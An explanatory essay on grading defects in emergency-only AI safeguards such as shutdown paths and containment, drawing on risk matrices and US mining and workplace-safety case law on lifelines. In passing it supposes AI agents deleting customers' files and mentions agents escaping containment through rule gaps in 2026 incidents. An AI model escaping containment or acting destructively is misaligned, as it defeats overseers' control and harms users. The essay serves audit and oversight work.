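# Rating the severity of AI safeguards that are needed only in an emergency

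## What is being rated, and why ordinary risk scores rate it low

An emergency-only safeguard is a protection that matters only after something else has gone wrong, such as a lifeboat or a fire sprinkler. Companies that develop and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems also depend on such safeguards, above all the ability to stop a system that misbehaves and to keep a system under test away from the outside world. An auditor who finds one of these safeguards defective has to grade the defect, which is hard because the safeguard may have sat idle for years and may sit idle for years more. The auditor could rate a broken shutdown command as a grave fault, or could lower the rating because anyone is unlikely to need the command before it is repaired. Regulators of mines and other hazardous industries met this problem long before AI auditors did, and they have not all solved it the same way.

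### Safeguards that sit idle

A shutdown path consists of the people, authority, commands and machinery needed to stop a running AI system. Suppose a company runs thousands of copies of an AI agent (a model that takes actions on computers with little supervision), and the copies start deleting customers' files. Someone has to notice, and someone with the authority to halt a service that earns revenue has to decide to do so. The command then has to reach every copy, including those on a cloud account that the night shift rarely uses. On an ordinary day none of this happens, so if the on-call engineer's permission to issue the command lapses, the service keeps running as before.

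Containment means the limits that keep an AI system's actions inside an approved environment. A developer measuring an agent's hacking skill might give it mock targets on a closed network, with rules that block any route to the internet. A gap in those rules has no visible effect while the agent sticks to the mock targets, but it matters once an agent goes through it, as agents did in several incidents in 2026.

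An output filter, by contrast, runs continuously, checking the model's answers as they go out and blocking the harmful ones, so its mistakes turn up in complaints and logs. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample audit plan that covers both kinds of safeguard. For the filter, the auditor can ask for production metrics and records of past evasions. For incident response, which includes containment and the ability to roll back a model, the evidence includes tabletop exercises, and the plan gives "untested capability" as one reason to audit it.

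Particle physicists build the same split into their equipment. At CERN, the European physics laboratory, a control system runs a detector from day to day, and a separate safety system overrides it when hazardous conditions appear (Sakharov, 2026, *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*).

Safety engineers call some of these safeguards mitigation functions. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (Jahanian, 2025) calls a function preventive if it lowers the chance of a hazardous event, and a mitigation function if it only limits the damage afterwards. (SIL is safety integrity level, a grade from 1 to 4 for how much depends on a protective function.) A shutdown path is plainly a mitigation function. Containment could be either, depending on which event the analyst treats as the hazardous one. It is mitigation if the event is "the agent tries to get out" and preventive if the event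 is "the agent reaches a stranger's server". An auditor should say which event is meant, since the two can have very different frequencies.

### Demand rate, failure on demand, harm

A finding is a deficiency that an auditor or inspector records. Its severity rating determines how urgently the company must fix it and what happens if the company does not. The rating depends on three quantities, whether or not the auditor writes them down.

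A demand is an occasion on which the safeguard has to work, and the demand rate, d, is the expected number of demands per year. Engineers who design protective systems for industrial plants call a function low-demand if it acts only on demand and no more than once a year (*Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand*, 2015). A shutdown path will hopefully meet this definition, but an output filter faces far more than one demand a year.

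The probability of failure on demand, q, is the chance that the safeguard fails when it is needed. *Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis* (2020) separates dangerous failures, where the protection does not respond to a real hazard, from safe failures, where it may act with no hazard present. Only dangerous failures count towards q. A safe failure, such as a shutdown path halting a healthy service, is easy to notice, but a path that cannot halt a dangerous service gives no sign of the fault until someone tries to use it. A company's own log of shutdown trouble will therefore probably over-represent safe failures.

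The same paper calculates q from the failure chances of the parts of a protective chain: the sensors, the decision logic, and the equipment that acts. In a shutdown path, the corresponding parts would be whoever notices the trouble, whoever decides, and the command with the machinery behind it. If their failure chances were 0.05, 0.10 and 0.02 (invented numbers), q would be about 0.17, their sum. (The exact figure is 0.162 if the parts fail independently, but adding is close enough when the numbers are small.) More than half of that q comes from the human decision, which an auditor who tests only the command would not examine.

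The value of q also changes over time, and engineers compute its average as mean unavailability, the share of time that the protection is not working. If a lapsed permission disabled the path for three months last year, that alone gives an average q of about 0.25 for the year. Once the auditor finds that the path is not working, q is 1 until someone repairs it.

Harm given failure, L, is the expected loss if the emergency occurs and the safeguard fails. Estimates of L can be badly wrong even in a field where the physics is well understood. In September 2008 an electrical fault at CERN's Large Hadron Collider released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. Sakharov recounts that the flow was well above that of the maximum credible incident in an earlier risk analysis.

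Jahanian writes risk as frequency times severity, and gets the frequency of an outcome by multiplying the rate of hazardous events by the chance that the protections fail. In the notation above:

expected yearly harm = d × q × L

This counts only the emergencies in which the safeguard fails. An emergency usually does some damage even when the safeguard works, and Jahanian's model keeps the smallest possible loss above zero for that reason. Call that smaller loss L₀. The total is then d × [q × L + (1 − q) × L₀], and a defect that raises q from q₀ to q₁ adds

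d × (q₁ − q₀) × (L − L₀)

to the yearly bill. If the safeguard used to be reliable and is now dead, and L dwarfs L₀, the added harm is close to d × L.

### Severity, likelihood and risk

Severity is L, likelihood is d × q, and risk combines the two. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* from the United States National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly defines risk as typically a function of adverse impact and likelihood of occurrence. FIRST, the association of security teams behind the widely used CVSS scores for software vulnerabilities, has had to stress that the score measures severity, not risk. Its *CVSS v3.1 User Guide* says so in a heading, and its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) repeats the point for the base score. Version 4.0 also adds letters to the score's name to show when it includes information about live threats or the local environment.

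Audit reports are often less careful. Gomez and colleagues give a sample finding about incident logs that lose the context investigators would need after an incident, a defect in something close to an emergency-only safeguard. The finding has a single "Risk Rating" of Medium, and its impact column cites both weaker analysis of causes and a higher likelihood of a repeat. A board member reading it cannot tell whether Medium means a moderate harm or a serious harm that the auditor thought improbable. Even NIST mixes these concepts. It describes "high risk" almost word for word as it describes high impact, without mentioning likelihood, and its scale for the "severity" of a vulnerability includes how exposed the weakness is and how far along the repair is.

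The phrase "severity rating" is misleading because it refers to the final grade, not L. The dispute is over whether that grade should include likelihood.

### What the grid does to a broken shutdown path

Most organisations score risk on a grid instead of multiplying real figures. They rate likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5 each, and the product is the risk score. A common version is the *Model matrix* (2026) from Britain's National Patient Safety Agency (NPSA), which classes scores of 1 to 3 as low risk, 4 to 6 as moderate, 8 to 12 as high, and 15 to 25 as extreme. The *Risk Grading Matrix* (2022) from ELFT, a London health trust, gives example frequencies for the likelihood scores, including once in 100 years for "rare" (1), once in 10 years for "unlikely" (2), and once in 4 days for "almost certain" (5).

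We can apply it to two AI findings, using invented losses. In the first, the shutdown path does not work at all, the company expects to need it once a century, and a failure would cost £1 billion. In the second, the output filter wrongly blocks a batch of harmless requests every four days, and each episode costs £500 in refunds. The middle column shows the shutdown path after repair, when it fails one in every hundred times it is needed.

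| | Shutdown path, dead | Shutdown path, repaired | Filter blocks harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events per year | 0.01 | 0.01 | 91 |
| Chance that an event does the harm | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Loss each time | £1 billion | £1 billion | £500 |
| Expected yearly harm | £10 million | £100,000 | about £46,000 |
| Likelihood score | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Consequence score | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Grid score | 5 (moderate) | 5 (moderate) | 10 (high) |

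The filter fault gets twice the score of the dead shutdown path, although its expected yearly harm is more than 200 times smaller. Arguably worse, the middle column shows that an auditor would enter the same score of 5 whether or not the shutdown path works. Repairing the path removes £9.9 million of expected harm a year, but the score doesn't change because a once-a-century event was already in the lowest likelihood band.

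The low rating comes partly from the arithmetic, because a rare event can never score above 5, whatever the loss. The top consequence band also has no upper limit. In NPSA's version it starts with claims above £1 million, so claims of £2 million and £2 billion both get a 5. The likelihood scale compresses differences too, but this raises the rare event's relative score, because a 9,000-fold gap in frequency becomes a ratio of five to one. Whether the final ranking puts the rare event too low or too high depends on which scale compresses the differences more.

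The grid's ranking can be right. With these refunds, the filter is the bigger expected loss unless a failed shutdown would cost more than about £4.6 million. If each episode cost close to £10,000, the top of the "minor" band for claims, that break-even point would rise to about £91 million. In this example, multiplying the actual figures ranks the dead shutdown path first while still accounting for likelihood, so the grid's error comes from its coarse bands. The shutdown path's score also depends heavily on a guess about whether the emergency happens once a century or once a decade. Moving the emergency from "rare" to "unlikely" doubles the score to 10, level with the filter.

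Hospital risk scores show the same effect. Advice from Gloucestershire Hospitals scores patients' daily, mostly harmless falls at 5 or 10, and the rare fall that breaks a hip at 4 or 8. In aviation, *General aviation policy framework appendix B*, from the British regulator, the CAA, gives a rare event of very high impact a 5 and an almost certain event of low impact a 10. But a grid in a safety report for the NHS's *Core Information Standard* gives the same score, 3, to a catastrophic event of very low likelihood and a minor event of very high likelihood.

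NIST reaches its score in two steps that correspond to d and q. The assessor first rates how often the event occurs; for accidents, less than once in ten years is Very Low. The assessor then rates the chance that the event, once it occurs, does harm, which is Very High with a dead shutdown path. Together these give an overall likelihood of Low, which combines with High impact (a band that includes loss of life) to give Low risk. A working shutdown path gets an overall likelihood of Very Low, but its risk is also Low. The two risk ratings differ only when the impact is Very High, where the dead path rates Moderate and the working one Low. A fault that occurs more than 100 times a year also rates Low if its effect is limited, and Moderate if its effect is "serious".

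ELFT notes that its scores are not a precise mathematical measure of risk, and NIST warns that the results of these grids may be very coarse. When too many risks fall at the same level, NIST suggests that decision-makers ask how bad the impact of each would be if it did materialise, and give priority to risks that would set off others. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 problems, including range compression (very different quantities share a band) and risk inversion (the larger risk gets the lower score), and proposes replacing the grids with fully quantitative methods. Those methods are suitable where there is a defensible figure for d, but such a figure may not exist for a shutdown path that nobody has yet needed.

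### What hangs on the rating

Under NPSA's instructions, the grade helps determine who in the organisation manages the risk, how soon the repair comes, and whether managers may accept the risk without fixing it. Gomez and colleagues put an owner and a due date beside their Medium finding. They also let past ratings inform the risk estimates auditors use to choose what to inspect next, so a low grade can mean that nobody inspects the same area the following year.

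A rating can also affect whether a system is allowed to run, since NIST's assessments feed into official decisions to authorise systems. In American mining law, labelling a violation "significant and substantial" can lead to stronger enforcement. Ratings can also affect what outsiders learn. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of the most advanced AI developers, with full reports for boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and summaries or redacted versions for everyone else, so an outsider may see the grade but little of the reasoning. It also proposes that findings include explicit assumptions, and for an emergency-only safeguard the assumed demand rate is an obvious one to include.

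There are two competing rules for setting the grade. Under one, the emergency presumption, the auditor rates a finding as if the emergency had already occurred. American mining law takes this approach to the lifelines that guide miners out through smoke. The rating then depends on q and L but not on the demand rate.

Under base-rate weighting, the auditor weights a finding by how likely the emergency is. The rating then uses the full product d × q × L, so a defect in a safeguard needed once a century counts a hundredth as much as the same defect in a safeguard needed once a year.

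## The mining-law rule that assumes the emergency

The leading American decision on the emergency presumption concerns lifelines in a Pennsylvania coal mine. A lifeline is a marked line along an escape route, which miners follow by hand when smoke is too thick to see through. In December 2007 a federal inspector found four of the mine's lifelines hanging where many miners could not reach them. The operator, Cumberland Coal Resources, argued for the next five years that the violations were not serious, because a fire was unlikely.

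### What the "significant and substantial" label does

Under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 (the Mine Act), inspectors from the Labor Department's Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) write a citation for each violation they find. An inspector adds the label "significant and substantial" (S&S) if the violation is of a kind that "could significantly and substantially contribute" to a mine hazard. An operator that disputes a citation goes first to an administrative law judge, then to the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (FMSHRC, or the Commission), and then to a federal court of appeals.

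The label usually raises the fine, but it matters more for what the inspector can do next. Commissioners Baker and Marvit set out the steps in *Secretary of Labor v. Consol Pennsylvania Coal Co* (September 2025). An S&S violation may also result from an "unwarrantable failure" to comply, which means roughly a fault worse than ordinary negligence. If another unwarrantable failure follows within 90 days, the inspector must order miners out of the affected area. Each further failure of this kind brings another order, until an inspection finds none. A mine with a pattern of S&S violations gets a written notice, after which a single new S&S violation within 90 days has the same effect.

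MSHA rarely issues a pattern notice. According to Plant Services' *U.S. Department of Labor finds no mining operations have significant reoccurring violations*, none of about 12,000 mines met the criteria for one in the year to September 2026, the third year in a row in which none did. The S&S label also has smaller consequences. Willa Perlmutter, a lawyer who represents the mining industry, points out in North American Mining's *This is reasonably likely to cause reasonably serious injury* (2026) that publicly traded companies must report their S&S violations to the securities regulator every quarter.

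The Labor Department has also claimed "unreviewable prosecutorial discretion" to remove the label from an alleged violation. When a judge asked the department to explain the terms of a settlement, it replied that it did not have to, and the judge refused to approve the settlement. The Commission backed the judge, and in March 2026 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, dismissed the department's challenge (Howard, *DC Circuit Dismisses Labor Secretary’s Bid to Scrap Citations*).

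S&S is a yes-or-no label, so a judge who takes account of how unlikely a fire is can only keep the label or remove it. An auditor with a five-point scale could lower the rating slightly.

### Four lifelines out of reach

In 2006, miners died after failing to escape disasters at the Sago, Aracoma and Darby mines, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *D.C. Circuit Court upholds determination involving MSHAs emergency lifeline standard*. Congress responded that June with the MINER Act, which requires operators to provide flame-resistant lifelines that show the direction of escape. MSHA had already issued an emergency rule in March, and it made the rule permanent in December. The operator must place each lifeline so that miners can use it "effectively to escape", and must mark where the line branches off to stored breathing equipment and refuges.

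Thomas Whitehair, who had inspected mines for 22 years, checked four escape routes at the Cumberland Mine and wrote one citation for each. The table lists the main defects as the Commission described them in *Secretary of Labor v. Cumberland Coal Resources, LP* (FMSHRC 2011).

| December 2007 | Escape route | Height of lifeline | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6th | Conveyor-belt tunnel (secondary route) | 7 ft 8 in | Hooks about 50 feet apart faced different ways; cables hung just below the line |
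| 7th | Rail tunnel (primary route) | Out of reach of many miners | Line ran above track equipment for 450 feet |
| 10th | Rail tunnel (primary route) | About 7 ft 6 in | Line ran above track equipment for 120 feet; miners could get hold of it only at one end |
| 11th | Rail tunnel (primary route) | About 7 ft 6 in | Line ran above track equipment for 300 feet |

Whitehair testified that in a real evacuation, miners in the belt tunnel would need a tool to flip the line off its hooks, first one way and then another. The line would then drop onto the cables, so they would have to let go of it and find it again on the far side. In the rail tunnels, the lead miner, blinded by smoke, would walk into the equipment and might tear the bag of his breathing apparatus. Nobody could shout a warning, because talking means taking the apparatus off. Whitehair thought miners delayed this way would eventually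 die of carbon monoxide poisoning, but he conceded on cross-examination that a fire or explosion with that much smoke was not reasonably likely.

That concession decided the first ruling. In *Secretary of Labor v. Cumberland Coal Resources LP*, administrative law judge Weisberger (2009) found that all four lifelines violated the rule, but he removed the S&S labels because the department had not shown that a fire or explosion was reasonably likely in normal mining. He also thought the company's negligence was low, and he set the fines at $3,000 each, for a total of $12,000 instead of the $39,161 the department had proposed.

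In October 2011 all five commissioners voted to restore the labels. Weisberger then raised the fines in *Decision on Remand*. The company appealed to the D.C. Circuit, which ruled against it in June 2013 in *Cumberland Coal Resources, LP v. Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission*, an opinion by Judge Sentelle.

### Why the hazard is delayed escape

The dispute turned on a test that the Commission had laid down in a 1984 case, Mathies Coal. To defend an S&S label, the Secretary of Labor had to prove four things. Here they are, applied to the lifeline in the belt tunnel:

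1. The operator violated a mandatory safety standard. Miners could not use this lifeline effectively, as the rule requires.
2. The violation contributes to a discrete safety hazard, meaning a measure of danger to safety. Miners in thick smoke would lose time reaching the line, freeing it and working it around the cables.
3. The hazard is reasonably likely to result in an injury. Whitehair testified that miners who lost this time might not get out at all.
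4. The injury is reasonably likely to be reasonably serious. He expected deaths.

Weisberger accepted the violation and the hazard but rejected the likelihood of injury because a fire was unlikely. The Commission found this inconsistent, because he had described the hazard as miners "not escaping quickly in an emergency", which already assumes an emergency. The remaining question was whether miners who fail to escape quickly get hurt, and he had believed the inspector on that. The Commission concluded that he had added his own requirement that an emergency be likely at this mine.

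The Commission had made a similar point a year earlier in Musser Engineering, a case about an inaccurate mine map that put miners at risk of breaking through into a flooded mine next door. The Secretary had to show that such a flood would probably hurt people, not that the inaccurate map would.

Suppose that the chance of a fire that fills the tunnel with smoke is 1 in 1,000 each year, that the badly hung line delays the miners in 80% of such fires, and that a delay seriously injures someone 60% of the time. Weisberger's approach in effect multiplies all three, which gives about 1 in 2,000 a year, a chance no one would call reasonably likely. The Commission's approach leaves out the 1 in 1,000, which is the demand rate, uses the 80% to help show that the violation contributes to the hazard, and takes the 60% as the likelihood of injury.

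If the fire itself had been called the hazard, the Secretary's case would have failed at once, because a lifeline that hangs too high does not start fires and so would not have contributed to that hazard. Even if a judge had found that it did contribute, the next question would have been whether a fire would hurt anyone, which would have made alarms, sprinklers and every other precaution in the mine relevant. The company argued in the D.C. Circuit that a hypothetical fire was not reasonably likely to cause serious injury. Sentelle replied that the hazard was delayed escape from a fire, and that the company was answering the wrong question. An auditor who finds a shutdown path that doesn't work has the same choice between defining the hazard as "an agent misbehaves" and as "an agent misbehaves and nobody can stop it in time", and the defect contributes only to the second.

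### The court's two reasons

The D.C. Circuit reviewed the Secretary's interpretation under Chevron deference, a doctrine named after a 1984 Supreme Court case. A court first asked whether the statute clearly settled the question. If not, the court accepted the agency's reading as long as it was reasonable.

The Mine Act covers violations that "could" contribute to a hazard. At the first stage, the Secretary argued that "could" refers to a violation's intrinsic capacity to contribute, without requiring any particular probability. The court disagreed. The statute also uses the adverbs "significantly and substantially", which imply a matter of degree, so the judges could not say that Congress had ruled out a probabilistic approach. They also found that the statute does not address whether to count the probability of the emergency itself.

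They did think the Secretary's reading was reasonable. Their first reason was that without the presumption, hardly any violation of an emergency standard could be S&S, because inspectors visit when there is no emergency and a bad lifeline almost never helps to cause one. The Commission had argued that even having no evacuation system would not be an S&S violation unless the inspector happened to find conditions likely to cause a fire or explosion on the same visit. The Commission thought this absurd, particularly after Congress had passed a law in 2006 to get miners out alive.

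The second reason came from the statute's reference to the "nature" of the violation. In a 1997 case about a pile of rubbish in a mine, the D.C. Circuit had held that this wording excludes surrounding conditions that are not themselves violations. The judges ignored most of the pile because it lay behind a curtain, outside the area where the standard applied. The likelihood of a fire usually has nothing to do with how someone hung the lifeline, so a judge who weighs that likelihood is looking at something other than the violation.

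The first reason depends heavily on the label being yes or no. If a violation must be "reasonably likely" to cause injury and emergencies are rare, then discounting by the emergency's likelihood means almost no violation of an emergency safeguard will get the label. On a scale of expected losses, a missing evacuation system would still rank well above a loose hook after the same discount. The second reason doesn't depend on a yes-or-no label, but it relies on particular words in the Mine Act, and other rating schemes may have no similar wording.

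Mining law already had a similar presumption. In 1986 the Commission held that proof of overexposure to coal dust is enough to presume a likelihood of injury, because nobody can work out how much one overexposure adds to a lung disease that takes years to develop. In the lifeline case, by contrast, the inspector could judge the probability and said a fire was unlikely, but the Commission held that this did not matter.

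### The company's case

The company had a respectable argument from the text. The phrase "could significantly and substantially contribute" suggests that chance should be assessed, and if chance matters, it is odd to count the probability of every event in the sequence except the least likely one, the emergency. Sentelle conceded that the phrase might properly cover all the probabilities, including that of the emergency.

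Precedent also supported the company. In National Gypsum (1981), the Commission had said that an S&S finding must rest on the particular facts surrounding the violation. It had also rejected an interpretation that would have made almost every violation S&S, excluding only those with no potential to injure anyone. Here, the facts included a statement by the government's own inspector that the emergency was not reasonably likely. The company argued that if judges assume the emergency anyway, every breach of an evacuation standard becomes S&S and the label no longer separates serious violations from the rest.

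Its third argument was that, by assuming the emergency, the Commission had relieved the Secretary of the burden of proving both the hazard and the likelihood of injury. An injury would require a delayed escape, which could happen only in an emergency.

The court answered the burden-of-proof objection by saying that nothing in the Mathies test forbids the presumption. The Commission had considered the question only once before, in Manalapan Mining (1996), and had split without setting a precedent. Administrative law judges, meanwhile, had been assuming emergencies for years. So the company could not point to a settled rule that the Commission had broken. This seems right, but it shows only that the Commission was free to choose whether to presume an emergency.

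The court conceded more in its answer on National Gypsum. It said that the earlier case concerned a rule for all violations, while this one covered only emergency measures, for which the stakes are much higher. The Secretary would also still have to show a reasonable likelihood of injury, which the rule rejected in 1981 did not require. But the court accepted that the presumption might make "many or most" violations of emergency measures S&S. The company was therefore largely right about the effect, but the court was willing to allow it for this class of safeguard.

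### Why other safeguards did not count

The company also cited its fire suppression, carbon monoxide monitors and escape training, and pointed out that miners could feel their way out along the conveyor belt. It argued that the Commission could not decide how likely an injury was while refusing to consider what made injury less likely.

Sentelle gave two reasons for leaving out the other precautions. If miners are in an emergency where they need the lifeline, those precautions have already failed. The statute also focuses on the violation, so safety measures unrelated to it are irrelevant.

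The first of these works well for fire suppression, since miners groping for a lifeline in smoke are past the point where suppression could have helped. It doesn't work as well for the conveyor belt, which would still be there in the smoke. The court also relied on evidence about the belt. Miners train to use lifelines, so they would lose time looking for one before they thought of the belt. The belt has no markers to show which way is out, and it does not lead to the refuges. Whitehair had described how miners at the Alma mine in 2006 tried to follow a power cable and became disoriented, and one went the wrong way and died.

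The Commission relied on Buck Creek Coal (1995), a decision by another federal appeals court, the Seventh Circuit. The mine operator in that case had pointed to much the same equipment. The court replied that mines have such precautions because fires are so dangerous, so having them does not show that a fire poses no serious risk. The Commission added that if each safeguard excused the failure of the others, an inspector could not use the label until all of them had stopped working.

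### What the Secretary still had to prove

Under the 2013 ruling, the emergency is assumed, but the Secretary must still show that the defect would probably lead to a serious injury once miners needed the safeguard. In Rushton Mining (1989), the Commission refused to call an escape-route violation S&S because the Secretary had not shown that serious injury was reasonably likely "in the event of an evacuation". In the Cumberland case, it said that smaller defects might well not have been S&S either. The lifelines in that case were defective over long distances, and in ways that would confuse people in the dark. A single misplaced hook next to the exit would presumably not have been S&S.

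The U.S. Department of Labor overstated the ruling in its press release when it said the court had held that failing to keep lifelines usable is an S&S violation regardless of how likely an emergency is. The court did hold that the likelihood of an emergency doesn't matter, but it upheld four S&S findings on their evidence and did not declare every unusable lifeline S&S.

The presumption also applies only to emergency standards. For a damaged power cable or an unguarded machine, judges assume that normal mining continues and consider what is likely to happen. Lifelines are clearly emergency equipment, and in May 2014 the FMSHRC treated another lifeline case as "controlled by" the Cumberland decision. Other equipment is harder to classify. Some electrical enclosures in mines exist to stop a spark inside the box from igniting gas outside it, so they too matter only after something has gone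 wrong. But when Baker and Marvit dealt with cracked covers on a mining machine's lights in 2025, they treated the violation as an ordinary one. They looked at how much methane the mine released and whether it had ignited before, rather than assuming that a light had failed and ignited the gas.

### The penalty points for likelihood

MSHA works out the fines it proposes with a points formula in a federal regulation, 30 CFR 100.3. In the version that applied to the Cumberland citations, the gravity of a violation can earn up to 88 points. Severity accounts for up to 20 of these and the number of people affected for up to 18. Likelihood accounts for the other 50, on this scale:

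| Likelihood of the event | Points |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Unlikely | 10 |
| Reasonably likely | 30 |
| Highly likely | 40 |
| Has occurred | 50 |

A lifeline defect that could kill gets 20 points for severity, plus 18 if it affects ten or more people. Gravity then totals 68 points if the inspector marks the event "reasonably likely" and 48 if the inspector marks it "unlikely". That 20-point difference is the same as between a fatal injury and one that causes no lost workdays, so the choice of presumption could change the fine considerably.

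When scoring severity and the number of people affected under the formula, the inspector assumes that the event happens. For likelihood, the inspector rates the chance of the event that the safety standard is meant to guard against, and the regulation has no separate instruction for emergency standards. For a lifeline, that event could be the fire or the failed escape, so the points scale leaves open the question that the Commission and the court answered for the S&S label.

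Judges set the final fine, and when they do, they come closer to presuming the emergency. Although Weisberger refused to assume a fire when he decided on the label, he assumed one when he set the fine. He rated the gravity "more than moderate" because miners could die "in the event of a fire or explosion". The Commission then used this finding against his ruling on the label, saying he had already accepted that serious injuries were likely in an evacuation. Baker and Marvit quote a general rule from a 1996 decision that the seriousness of a violation depends on "the effect of the hazard if it occurs".

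### The test since 2013

Later decisions have mostly been about where likelihood belongs in the test. In *Knox Creek Coal Corporation v. Secretary of Labor*, Wynn (2016) wrote for the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for several states, including Virginia and West Virginia. The case involved four violations, three of them badly sealed electrical enclosures. The court reasoned that the hazard element of the Mathies test mainly deals with how likely the violation is to cause harm, while the two injury elements mainly deal with how bad the harm would be. A judge should therefore take the hazard as given when considering the injury elements. Stafford notes that the court thought the Commission had used the wrong standard for three of the four violations, though this did not change the result.

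For this reason, the Commission made the hazard element stricter. In Newtown Energy (August 2016), it required a reasonable likelihood that the hazard would occur. That October, it described the inquiry as how much more likely the violation makes the hazard, and in Peabody Midwest (2020) it wrote the requirement into the test. This could have revived the old argument about lifelines. If the Secretary must show that delayed escape is reasonably likely, an operator can argue that it is no more likely than the fire, unless the judge assumes the emergency at this stage too.

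Baker and Marvit rejected the Newtown and Peabody version and most of the original Mathies test in September 2025. The case involved a missing pin on a roof support and the cracked light covers, with fines of $383 and $355. They argued that the test had moved towards the standard for "imminent danger", a more serious category for which an inspector can clear the area at once. They also cited a 1977 Senate committee report that approved of treating all but "purely technical" violations as S&S. A judge should now apply the statute's words directly. The Secretary must show that miners could be exposed to the violation and that it could contribute significantly and substantially to a hazard, but no longer has to prove that an injury is reasonably likely or that it would be serious.

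The decision expressly keeps the emergency presumption. Judges should still consider breaches of emergency standards "in light of an emergency situation" and ignore redundant safety measures. But when the company complained in 2013 that nearly every emergency violation would now be S&S, the D.C. Circuit answered in part that the Secretary still had to show a reasonable likelihood of injury. Under the Commission's new approach, the Secretary no longer has to show this, so the company's complaint has more force than it did then.

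### After Chevron

The Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024). Courts must now decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, and can no longer accept an agency's reading just because it is reasonable. This matters for the emergency presumption because the D.C. Circuit found only that it was reasonable.

The Cumberland ruling still stands. The Supreme Court said in Loper Bright that reliance on Chevron does not by itself justify overruling an earlier decision, so the D.C. Circuit will probably keep following its own precedent. But an operator can instead appeal to the appeals court for the area where the mine is, as Perlmutter explains in North American Mining. If that court has never ruled on the presumption, it could interpret the statute for itself.

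Such a court might well reach the same answer. The argument from the "nature" of the violation is about what the statute means and does not depend on deferring to anyone. The Knox Creek ruling supports this, since according to Circuit Barrister's *Fourth Circuit* (2016) the judges refused to give Chevron deference to the Secretary's litigation positions and still ruled for the Secretary. The Supreme Court also sent one Mine Act case back to be reconsidered after Loper Bright, and the department won again in the D.C. Circuit's *Secretary of Labor v. KC Transport, Inc* (2026). That decision gives little guidance on S&S, however, because the dispute was over whether a repair site for coal trucks counts as a "mine", and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Ruling on MSHA Jurisdiction Leaves Key Questions Unanswered* (2026) describes the decision as confined to its facts.

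The Commission's account of the law may not help the department much. The D.C. Circuit rejected the argument that "could" refers to a violation's intrinsic capacity to contribute to a hazard, reasoning that the adverbs leave room for probability. Baker and Marvit write that the court accepted that argument. Their mistake might have done little harm under Chevron, when the Secretary's reading only had to be reasonable. Now that a court has to find the best reading, an operator can quote the passage in which the D.C. Circuit declined to say that the text rules out the operator's view.

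Consol has challenged the new approach in an appeal to the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania. Writing in North American Mining in April 2026, Perlmutter expected the case to be ready for a decision by the summer or early autumn. Her firm filed a brief supporting Consol on behalf of two trade associations. She objects that neither side had asked the Commission to replace the test, and predicts that "pretty much everything" will now be S&S. She also mentions hearing anecdotally that inspectors had not changed how they use the label. Baker and Marvit say they did not intend to change the number of S&S citations.

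The commissioners are divided. Mary Lu Jordan, then the chair, agreed with the result in the Consol case but did not join the reasoning about S&S. But in August 2026, Jordan and Baker (2026) applied the new approach to a power cable with a small hole in its insulation in *Secretary of Labor v. Prairie State Generating Company, LLC*, and sent the case back for a judge to look at the facts again. The new chair, Marco Rajkovich, agreed to send it back but wrote that he would not have adopted the approach.

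Neither the pin nor the light covers in the Consol case came under an emergency standard, so the Third Circuit could restore the older test and leave the presumption in place. If it returned to the Peabody version, judges would again have to find that the hazard was reasonably likely to occur, and operators with defective lifelines could again argue that a delayed escape is no more likely than the fire.

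## How other safety regimes rate protection that is rarely needed

Regulators of workplaces, dams, reactors, medical devices and aircraft have all had to decide how to rate a fault that does no harm until something else goes wrong. Some use a presumption far more widely than the mining courts do, and one agency uses it for one kind of safeguard but rejects it for another. The schemes are easiest to compare by finding the step, if any, where the likelihood of the emergency changes the rating.

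### Workplace safety: serious if an accident happens

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) covers most American workplaces outside the mines. Its inspectors must decide whether each violation they find is "serious". Under section 17(k) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the label applies if there is "a substantial probability that death or serious physical harm could result". An employer can avoid the label by showing that it did not know of the violation and could not reasonably have known.

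This wording is ambiguous in much the same way as the Mine Act's. "Substantial probability" could apply to the whole chain from violation to accident to injury, or only to the step from accident to injury.

In the Ninth Circuit case *California Stevedore & Ballast Co. v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Com'n* (1975), dockworkers in San Francisco had unloaded a ship through a hatch with one of the hatch's beams left in place but unsecured. The beam probably wouldn't have come loose, but if it had fallen, it would probably have killed or badly injured someone. The company argued that the Secretary of Labor had to prove both that an accident was likely and that it would probably cause death or serious injury. The judges called the relevant section of the law "artlessly and ambiguously drafted" and accepted the Secretary's view that only the likely harm from an accident mattered, not the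 likelihood of the accident itself.

They relied partly on deference to the Secretary, which carries less weight since the Supreme Court's Loper Bright decision. But they also reasoned for themselves that Congress could not have wanted employers to guess at the odds of an accident when deciding whether to obey a safety rule. That argument seems especially strong for emergency-only safeguards, because an employer who ignores the rule and assumes no emergency will happen will usually be right, and so has little reason to start complying.

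In *Secretary of Labor v. Trinity Industries, Inc* (2007), the Third Circuit, which is now hearing Consol's appeal over the S&S label, called the same interpretation well settled and cited three other appeals courts that agreed. The owner of a foundry near Pittsburgh had hired a contractor to work on a furnace without first testing the insulation, which turned out to contain 5% asbestos. An administrative law judge removed the "serious" label and the $2,000 fine because there was no evidence that the contractor's workers had breathed in much of it. The appeals court restored the label because the violation was the failure to test and to warn, and unwarned workers could have been exposed to large amounts of asbestos without protection.

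Judge Tashima dissented. He accepted that the accident only had to be possible, but he thought the court should look at how much asbestos the workers could have breathed in, and for how long. In this case the exposure had lasted a few hours. He objected that the majority had made every failure to test for asbestos serious, whether or not anyone was exposed.

The disagreement was about which accident to presume. Anyone who presumes an emergency has to make this choice, and it can change L by a large factor. For example, an auditor who presumes that an AI agent is out of control still has to say whether that means one copy on a test server or thousands of copies with access to customers' files.

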